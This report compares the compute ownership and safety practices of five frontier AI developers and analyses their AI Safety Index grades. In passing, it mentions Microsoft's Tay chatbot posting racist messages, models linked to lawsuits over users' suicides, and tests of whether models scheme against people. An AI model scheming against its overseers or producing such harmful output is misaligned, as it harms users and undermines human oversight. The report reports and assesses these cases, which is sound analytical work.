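# Safety practices of integrated and independent frontier AI developers compared

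## What makes an AI developer integrated or independent?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Five often come up in debates about AI safety: Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google and its parent, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They sell similar products but differ widely in what they own. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, while Anthropic rents nearly all the computing capacity it uses, much of it from Google.

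An integrated developer is a frontier developer that also owns the data centres, cloud business or chip designs its models run on. An independent developer gets most of its computing power from other companies. The label "independent" can mislead, since these developers rely on other companies the most for computing power. Integration is a matter of degree, and how integrated a developer is has changed for several of the five since 2025.

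It is unclear whether being integrated or independent affects how carefully a company handles dangerous models. A rich parent company might give a laboratory more time to be careful, or it might rush the laboratory's models into products with billions of users. Leadership or mission might matter more than either. Testing these ideas requires first classifying companies as integrated or independent.

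### The layers of the business

Chip design is the lowest layer. AI models run on specialised processors, and most developers buy theirs from Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market. A few companies design their own processors, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Even Google relies on contract manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make the physical chips.

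Data centres house the chips along with their power, cooling and networks, and the industry measures them by electrical capacity. Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained its Grok models, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*.

The third layer is cloud sales, which means renting that capacity to others. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, known as "neoclouds", rent out almost only AI chips.

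Model training sits above these, and all five companies do it themselves. Consumer distribution is the top layer, made up of the apps and websites through which people use a model. A company with a search engine or a social network can make a new model available to a huge audience in a day, while other companies have to win users themselves or pay someone else to sell for them.

Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models, is the costly input. The best figures come from Anthropic, which published its prospectus in October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That was a little over half of its $16.3 billion revenue for the period,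 down from twice its revenue a year earlier.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took about two thirds. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much it will need and pay for any excess. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

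The machines are expensive even for a developer that owns them. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $135–145 billion for the year. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash that quarter, slightly less than its capital spending of $34.9 billion. Unlike an independent developer, Meta has one of the world's most profitable advertising businesses to cover most of the cost.

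### Google, Meta and xAI

Google is easy to classify as integrated because it owns every layer. It designs TPUs, runs them in its own data centres, rents them out through Google Cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts those models into Search, Android and YouTube. In 2026 it released four versions of its eighth-generation TPU, including one for training and one for answering users in real time, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026). Crux AI, its joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, will also rent TPUs to customers who prefer not to use Google Cloud. But Google also rents GPU capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*.

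Meta owns data centres on an enormous scale and designs some of its own chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) family, which it introduced in 2023 mainly for ranking and recommending content. It also relies on other companies for much of its computing power. Techzine's *Meta plans to sell excess AI computing power as a cloud service* lists a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave and a $27 billion one with Nebius. In December 2026 Infobae, citing a Bloomberg report, said Meta was close to renting about 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs through Crux AI, possibly for five years, and was in separate talks with Google Cloud. The parties had signed neither deal.

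Does Meta sell cloud capacity? The question took some following through 2026:

- In May its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that selling spare computing power was "definitely on the table".
- At the start of July Bloomberg's sources described a business in the making that might sell both hosted models and "raw" capacity, as The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* relayed.
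- Later that month Meta was in early talks to lease up to $10 billion of compute to Anthropic over two years. According to CNA's *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*, the talks grew complicated because Meta had no business selling computing power.
- In September Meta (2026) launched an Enterprise Platform that offers companies its Muse models, its agents and its coding tools. It had still announced no specific plan to lease out data-centre space, as Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* noted.
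- In December Infobae still had the company exploring the idea.

As of early December 2026, Meta sells the use of its models but has no public cloud like those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and no signed deal for it to rent out raw computing capacity is publicly known.

xAI took an unusual route. It began as a start-up and built very large data centres of its own within a few years, filling Colossus 1 with Nvidia chips. Then it changed hands. On 2 February 2026 a corporate filing in Nevada completed its merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026). In May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and carry on inside SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. The older name is still the handier one. xAI had already bought the social network X in 2025, which gave Grok a large existing audience,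 where OpenAI and Anthropic had to build theirs through their own apps. The merger added SpaceX's rockets and the Starlink satellite service to the same group, as Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* sets out.

SpaceX also now rents out computing capacity. Since May, Anthropic has had the use of all of Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month. Technical problems were part of the reason for the deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX ran into data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. By then it had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

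### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's dependence is easy to document because its prospectus had to disclose its largest contracts. Even if it leaves the computing capacity idle, it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). It expects to pay a further $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and others will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Totals vary with what is counted. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives more than $500 billion across six partners over a decade, while Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion. Both totals are very large relative to Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year.

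Anthropic's main suppliers own stakes in it. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9%, by Bloomberg's calculation, and also holds about $6.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. An agreement caps Amazon's stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Bloomberg and Daily Sabah both give figures for Amazon's investment that add up to $33 billion, but they differ on how much it has already paid in. Bloomberg reports $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come, while Daily Sabah reports at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion to come.

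Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court papers that The New York Times reported on in March 2025. Anthropic has issued many shares since, so Google's current stake is less certain.

Anthropic's filing names only chips designed by other companies, namely Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. But Anthropic holds some equipment more directly than an ordinary cloud customer would. It leases TPU hardware on five-year terms, and Rijo describes $42 billion of notes with the chip company Broadcom that cover chip rent, with 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for the infrastructure company Fluidstack to build data centres in Texas and New York to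 Anthropic's requirements.

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so it has published nothing comparable, and this outline relies on what it and its partners chose to announce. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI then signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, in addition to a large agreement with Oracle under Stargate, its programme of American data centres. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which made Amazon a backer of both independent developers.

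OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic towards having its own hardware. In October 2025 it announced a chip it was designing with Broadcom, and AMD granted it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if it bought enough AMD processors, which may make OpenAI a part-owner of its supplier. Later deals have probably changed these figures, especially the ownership stakes. These figures are weaker evidence than Anthropic's filing, and Anthropic may seem more dependent partly because it has disclosed more.

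### The five companies, layer by layer

The table shows the position in late 2026, except that the OpenAI column rests on older announcements.

| Layer | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (SpaceX) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Own TPUs | Own MTIA chips for some work; also buys Nvidia's | Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 | Own design with Broadcom; also Nvidia, AMD and others | Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips |
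| Data centres | Owns; rents some from SpaceX | Owns; rents from CoreWeave, Nebius, Google and Oracle | Owns Colossus 1 and 2 | Mostly rents: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon | Mostly rents: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Cloud sales | Google Cloud | Model access only | Rents capacity to Anthropic and Google | Model access only | Model access only, about half of revenue through the big clouds |
| Model training | Gemini | Muse | Grok | GPT | Claude |
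| Consumer distribution | Search, Android, YouTube | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | X, Grok | ChatGPT | Claude apps |
| Class | Integrated | Integrated | Integrated, with room for argument | Independent | Independent |
| Main sources | Infobae; The Decoder | Techzine; The Straits Times; Infobae | The Insider; The Decoder; Outlook Business | Company announcements, 2025–26 | Hindustan Times; Tom's Hardware |

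### Where the line blurs

Google supplies Anthropic's chips, owns some of its shares, and both sells and competes with Anthropic's models. In its filing, Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these partners can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

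Integrated and independent developers are not cleanly separate, which matters for any comparison between them. Google profits from the success of both Gemini and its competitor Claude. SpaceX trains Grok while collecting $15 billion a year from a rival. If commercial pressure affects safety practices, some of the pressure on both groups comes through the same few companies.

xAI is the hardest to place. On the definition above it is integrated, since it trains on machines that it or its parent owns. But until February 2026 it was a start-up living on investors' money, with no established cloud business and with another company's chips in its racks, and in those respects it looked more like OpenAI than like Google. Much of the record on its safety work dates from that period. With only five companies, moving one from one column to the other can change a result, so any finding about integration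 should hold up with xAI counted either way.

A rough test of whether a developer is integrated is whether it could keep training frontier models if every outside compute contract ended tomorrow. Google could, and Meta and xAI probably could too, at least until they needed new chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop nearly all of their work.

### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct means what a developer does about the risks of its models. It has four parts, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

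The first is commitments. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A pause commitment is a promise to stop development or release if those safeguards are not ready.

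The main disclosure is the system card, or model card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. When a company tests thoroughly but publishes late, outsiders know as little in the meantime as if it had never tested.

Model behaviour is what the models do in tests and when the public uses them. Concerns about it increasingly involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. An agent can send messages, run code or break into a computer, so its mistakes can affect other people and systems directly.

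The last area is incident response, which covers how quickly a company notices a problem, whom it tells, and what it changes. A lapse is a documented broken commitment, missing disclosure or safety failure. Unsubstantiated allegations, even plausible ones, do not count as lapses.

In a scorecard, an outside body compares companies by grading them on stated criteria. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business both have this legal form.

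## How could integration, leadership or mission affect safety?

Google owns its data centres and Anthropic rents them, but this difference affects safety only if it changes something for the people who decide when to release a model, such as how badly they need new revenue or who can overrule them. Leadership and mission also affect safety only if they influence decisions. Many of the published arguments about these links come from the companies' executives, who have an interest in presenting their own position as the safe one.

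### How integration could help

A developer with a rich parent company can take longer to release a model. Google earns enough from search advertising that Gemini doesn't have to pay for itself immediately, so Google DeepMind could test models for longer and hold back one that did badly. Google's cash already freed DeepMind's scientists to do research with less worry about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis.

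Hassabis has made a similar point about advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Hassabis responded that Google had "no plans" for ads in Gemini and felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). Turning down ad revenue differs from delaying a dangerous model, though, and is easier for a company that sells so many ads elsewhere.

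Hassabis's experience at Google suggests that a parent company's money isn't enough to protect a lab from commercial pressure. He has said that, if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer. He wanted the world's best scientists to work together, much as physicists do at CERN, on the last stages of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He thought this might take a decade or two longer. Instead, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, he found himself in a "ferocious, consumer-facing commercial race", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*.

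A large firm also has more to lose from a scandal. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who used to work at Google, told Business Insider that Google had big chatbots before anyone else but held them back to protect its reputation. In 2016, Microsoft had to take its chatbot Tay offline after it posted racist messages. But fear of embarrassment may make a company careful only about failures the public would notice quickly, and may not lead it to test for rarer and more severe risks.

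Hassabis argues that customers add to this pressure, because businesses that buy AI want guarantees about safety, security and data handling. That may be true, but it applies to any developer that sells to businesses, including Anthropic.

Integrated developers may also have an advantage in security. Google and Meta had spent years defending their data centres and billions of user accounts before they trained frontier models. They could use the same teams to stop thieves from copying a model or to notice when an agent misbehaves. This is only a hypothesis, and any advantage would depend on whether the security team can see and change what the AI laboratory does.

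### How integration could hurt

The rest of the company may want a model released sooner than the laboratory would like. Google's response to ChatGPT is a well-known example. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reports that, according to employees, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and accepted more risk. The leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, then called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles and suggested that it might have to compromise to speed up releases.

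These are employees' accounts from 2023, and they concern AI ethics in general more than severe risks. But they show how a threat to one product can change the rules for a whole company. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how DeepMind, which for years faced no pressure to add to Google's profits, has since become central to remaking the company's main products. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in August 2026, oversees both frontier research and the Gemini app, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. A researcher who wants to delay a launch may therefore have to persuade someone who is also responsible for the app's success.

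Integration also removes outsiders who could refuse to help. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes this argument with an imaginary industry of five companies, each the only one of its kind. They separately make the chips, write the operating systems, collect training data, train the base models and adapt those models for use. If any of the five became worried about where AI was heading, it could slow the others down, although probably none could stop them completely. If a single company did all five jobs, the outcome would depend entirely on how careful that company was.

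This argument only works if the developer can't switch suppliers. Anthropic has several, so one that refused to serve it might lose the business to another. Integrated developers also depend on suppliers, since Meta and xAI buy Nvidia's chips. The difference in outside control between integrated and independent developers is therefore probably smaller than the imaginary industry suggests.

Finally, a safety team in a very large company may struggle to get the attention of executives who also run advertising, cloud services and phones. Managers at each extra layer can also soften the team's warnings. This too is a hypothesis. However, a large company also has more lawyers and compliance staff, who may slow down a launch for their own reasons.

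### How independence could help

A company that only makes AI has no search engine or social network to protect. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made the related argument that a team outside a public company has room to make choices that aren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He said this when he left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that plans to automate research in machine learning and other sciences.

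Dean was describing freedom in general, which a company can use to move faster as well as more carefully. Discovery Loop isn't fully independent, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its cloud computing. The advantage he describes may also shrink once an independent developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do.

Staff might also affect safety in opposite directions, though both effects are hypotheses. People who join a developer because they care about safety may object or resign if it neglects it. Good researchers are expensive to replace, so managers who expect this have a reason to keep their promises. But the same staff could come to believe that the world is safer if their own company wins, and then accept risks that they would criticise in a competitor.

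### How independence could hurt

Independent developers depend on outside funding, and to keep raising it they have to show growth. That requires a model at least as good as their competitors' models, and every month of extra testing puts that at risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the pressure to survive while keeping the company's values as "just incredible" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). He said that Anthropic was trying to keep growing its revenue tenfold each year. He has also said that if it sat on the sidelines, it would lose and stop existing.

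Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when he described this pressure, so having a lot of cash evidently didn't remove it. Google can tie much of its funding for Anthropic to Anthropic's revenue, so if a safety delay drove customers away, Anthropic could lose funding too.

Suppliers are the other source of pressure. After SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This sounds like the outside check that AI Impacts had in mind, except that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, as Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the condition wasn't in the press release and that it is unclear whether it is in the contract.

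SpaceX may also want the capacity back for ordinary business reasons. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* describes a 180-day base term followed by a 90-day cancellation period, which would let SpaceX take back the machines if it needed them for Grok. A developer that suddenly lost capacity would have to choose between serving customers, training new models and running safety research. Safety research might be cut first because it brings in no immediate revenue, though this is a guess.

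### Leadership

Who leads a company may matter more than how it is structured. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that Musk's condition was "less about the actual provision" than about "who's running the provision". If leadership matters more, a company's conduct should change when its leader does, even if its owner stays the same.

A recent change at Google DeepMind provides a test of whether leadership affects safety. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If Hassabis was holding back releases, new ones should now come with less testing or weaker safeguards.

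The change of leader from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu is an imperfect test of how leadership affects safety. Kavukcuoglu had worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years, so he may run things similarly. Google was also months late with its next flagship model and had lost several senior researchers, as Nolan notes, so any new haste could come from commercial trouble rather than the change of leader.

It is also hard to predict how a leader will affect safety. According to Mallaby, the classic criticism of Hassabis is that his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. Leaders can also change their minds while staying in their jobs. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that he remembered Musk as one of the loudest voices warning that AI threatened the human race. Musk now predicts a world of abundance.

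### Mission

If mission matters, companies founded for safety should make sacrifices that others refuse to make. Amodei claims that Anthropic does, saying that it makes its commercial position harder with "all this safety stuff", which he thinks it does more of than other companies. At an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, his interviewer raised the cynical view that "mission first" is just marketing.

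Giving up a large contract or delaying a finished model is better evidence of a company's priorities than publishing a safety framework, which all five companies could do with little sacrifice, whatever they believed. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* adds that similar frameworks at other companies don't prove that Anthropic led them to improve, because all the companies face the same regulators.

### Competition

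These explanations all assume that the companies have some choice. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition could push every frontier developer into a race to the bottom, even if none intends it. On this view, a careful company that slows down loses customers to a less careful one, so it either speeds up or loses influence. Structure, leadership and mission might then affect what companies publish but have little effect on when they release models.

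### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration helps: cash | Integrated developers delay models over safety more often | They release as fast as the others, with no more testing |
| Integration helps: reputation | They are especially careful with consumer products | They release products that they know to be harmful |
| Integration helps: security | They suffer fewer thefts and catch misbehaving agents sooner | Their breaches are as frequent and as slow to come to light |
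| Integration hurts: product pressure | Their lapses cluster around launches in major products | Their lapses have no connection with product launches |
| Integration hurts: no outside check | Suppliers sometimes restrict independent developers over safety | Suppliers restrict them only over money or capacity |
| Integration hurts: one voice among many | Executives overrule safety teams more often in large groups | Safety teams there stop launches as often as elsewhere |
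| Independence helps: focus and staff | Staff objections lead managers to change their plans | Staff object or resign and the plans go ahead |
| Independence hurts: funding and suppliers | Safeguards weaken near funding rounds or when compute is short | Safeguards hold at those times |
| Leadership | Conduct changes soon after a new leader arrives | Conduct stays the same under very different leaders |
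| Mission | Companies founded for safety give up revenue for it | They drop a commitment once it becomes expensive |
| Competition | All five loosen their safeguards after a competitor's advance | Some hold firm and stay at the frontier |

Some of these predictions are hard to check from outside, because companies rarely announce that an executive overruled a safety team. Comparing similar companies helps a little. Google and Meta are both integrated, so integration can't explain a large gap between their safety practices. A large gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both independent, would point towards leadership or mission as the cause.

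The effects of integration could also cancel out. If Google's money gave DeepMind three extra months and Google's product teams took them away, integration would appear to make no difference, even though it had affected the laboratory in two ways.

### The selection problem

If independent developers do turn out to behave more safely, independence might not be the cause, because people who care about safety may choose to work outside large companies. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, according to Fortune. They might have been just as careful if Google had hired all seven. OpenAI itself was founded to counter Google, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, so both independent developers were founded partly out of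 distrust of an earlier developer.

DeepMind is a useful exception because it shows how founders who wanted independence behaved inside an integrated company, although they had chosen to sell to Google in the first place. After the sale, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go, according to Mallaby's biography, but Google kept it.

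Selection continues after a company is founded, because researchers change employers. John Jumper, for example, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, moved to Anthropic in 2026. If the most safety-minded researchers tend to move in the same direction, the gap between integrated and independent developers will grow even if ownership has no direct effect on how anyone behaves.

The best way around this is to follow one company as its structure changes. Musk stayed in charge of xAI after it merged with SpaceX, so a clear change in xAI's safety conduct after the merger would be some evidence that structure matters. But SpaceX was also preparing to go public at the time, which could have changed xAI's conduct too.

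## How do expert scorecards rate the five companies?

Scorecards are the easiest way to compare the five companies because the same people grade all of them on the same criteria. The AI Safety Index covers the widest range of conduct. Its Summer 2026 edition ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and gave no company a grade above C+.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and its president is MIT professor Max Tegmark. The institute's strong views on AI policy affect what it chooses to measure.

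### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific practices or results that they can compare across companies. The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment** covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders can test a model before its release.
- **Current harms** covers results on safety benchmarks, users' privacy, serious incidents and military use.
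- **Safety frameworks** covers how well a company's published policy identifies risks, sets thresholds and says who is responsible.
- **Existential safety** covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** covers what a company publishes about its models, how it reports incidents and how it deals with lawmakers.

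The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, such as system cards, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. The institute's staff also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. The survey covered things that companies rarely publish, including their whistleblowing rules and their own use of unreleased models.

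Seven academics and non-profit leaders then graded the evidence. They skipped domains outside their expertise and gave each company a letter grade in the rest. The scale was absolute, so all nine companies could have earned an A. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another cared more about the company's own tests. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

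The letters stand for numbers on the American scale, where a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0. The institute appears to round down, because it gives Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| **Overall grade** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
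| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its written results. The C fits the rounding rule, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain, its score would have reached about 2.30. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about 16 times as large as that change, so it is much less likely to depend on one reviewer's opinion.

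The companies keep their overall order without ties only in safety frameworks and governance. In risk assessment the top three all have a C+, but the institute puts OpenAI first because it tested for a broader range of risks and worked with a more varied set of outside testers. One reviewer singled out Anthropic for its tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against people. OpenAI also ties with Anthropic in existential safety, and with Google DeepMind in current harms and information sharing.

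The reviewers explained some of the gaps in their comments. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and nothing in its framework that linked crossing a capability threshold to a decision about release. Meta earned credit for its analysis of how people might misuse its models, but lost some in governance for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it.

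Anthropic was the only company to publish both a description of how its models should behave and its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Its safety framework also received the top grade, but reviewers still found serious faults in it. One thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

None of the five companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. Such a trial measures how much better people with the model do at a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack, than people without it. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some developers paid the outside testers who evaluated their models.

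### Four editions since December 2024

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
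| *Companies* | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has scored highest in every edition. OpenAI started behind Google DeepMind, overtook it in July 2025 and has stayed ahead. Meta has improved each time. xAI improved after the first edition but has since lost all of that gain.

All five companies' scores rose between December 2024 and July 2025, but the Future of Life Institute had changed what it measured. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) included indicators for carbon offsets and for how companies collect data from the web, which the institute later dropped. It also replaced most of the transparency indicators. Under the new list, in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic's transparency grade rose from a D+ to an A- and OpenAI's rose from a D- to a B. Much of the rise probably came from the new indicators,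 because both companies are unlikely to have become so much more open in seven months.

The two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are easier to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition (2025) and added two on current harms, one for serious incidents and one for military use. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. Four people have graded every edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

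Between those editions, the overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed by less than 0.1, which is too little to interpret. Grades within individual domains changed more. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, which created the three-way tie. Anthropic offset that drop with better grades in current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Of the five companies, only xAI's overall score changed much, falling by 0.52.

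The Summer 2026 edition appears to be the latest. The institute published the first index on 11 December 2024 and, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025. A Winter 2026 edition may therefore be imminent or already out.

### How much the survey matters

In all four editions, only one of Meta and xAI answered the institute's survey, and that company ranked above the other. It was xAI in the first three editions and Meta in 2026.

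| Survey answered? | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public sources only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Answering the questions helps a company because it counts as an indicator in the information-sharing domain and gives reviewers facts they couldn't find elsewhere. In the first edition, the institute also lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company didn't engage with the questions.

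In that edition, xAI earned a C for transparency, above Anthropic's D+, although xAI had published no substantial safety tests before releasing its models. Meta matched or beat xAI in each of the other five domains, so xAI ranked above Meta only because of its transparency grade.

However, the survey can't explain xAI's fall in 2026. Since December 2025, xAI had dropped from a C to a D in information sharing and from a D to an F in governance, the domains where survey answers matter most. Restoring both grades would raise its score by about a third of a point to roughly 1.0, still well below Meta's 1.32. A company can also do well without answering the survey. Anthropic led the first two editions, though it only referred the institute to public sources for one and sent no response for the other.

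A refusal to answer may also say something about a company's attitude. But it can't show whether the company's engineers test their models carefully.

### What the grades leave out

The index can't easily distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. The index also leaves out how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Security is one area where integrated developers might have an advantage, but the index can't be used to test this.

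Most domains therefore reward good documentation to some degree. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies in the index, have not published a safety framework, yet both got a D- for safety frameworks, partly for signing voluntary commitments that one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

The current harms domain is the main exception, because it covers models' performance and the damage they have done. It still relies heavily on benchmarks, and the institute advises readers to treat good results as a minimum. Models with good benchmark results have also featured in lawsuits over users' suicides. The institute thinks the domain probably understates the harm AI does, because reviewers can't easily measure or compare effects such as psychological dependence.

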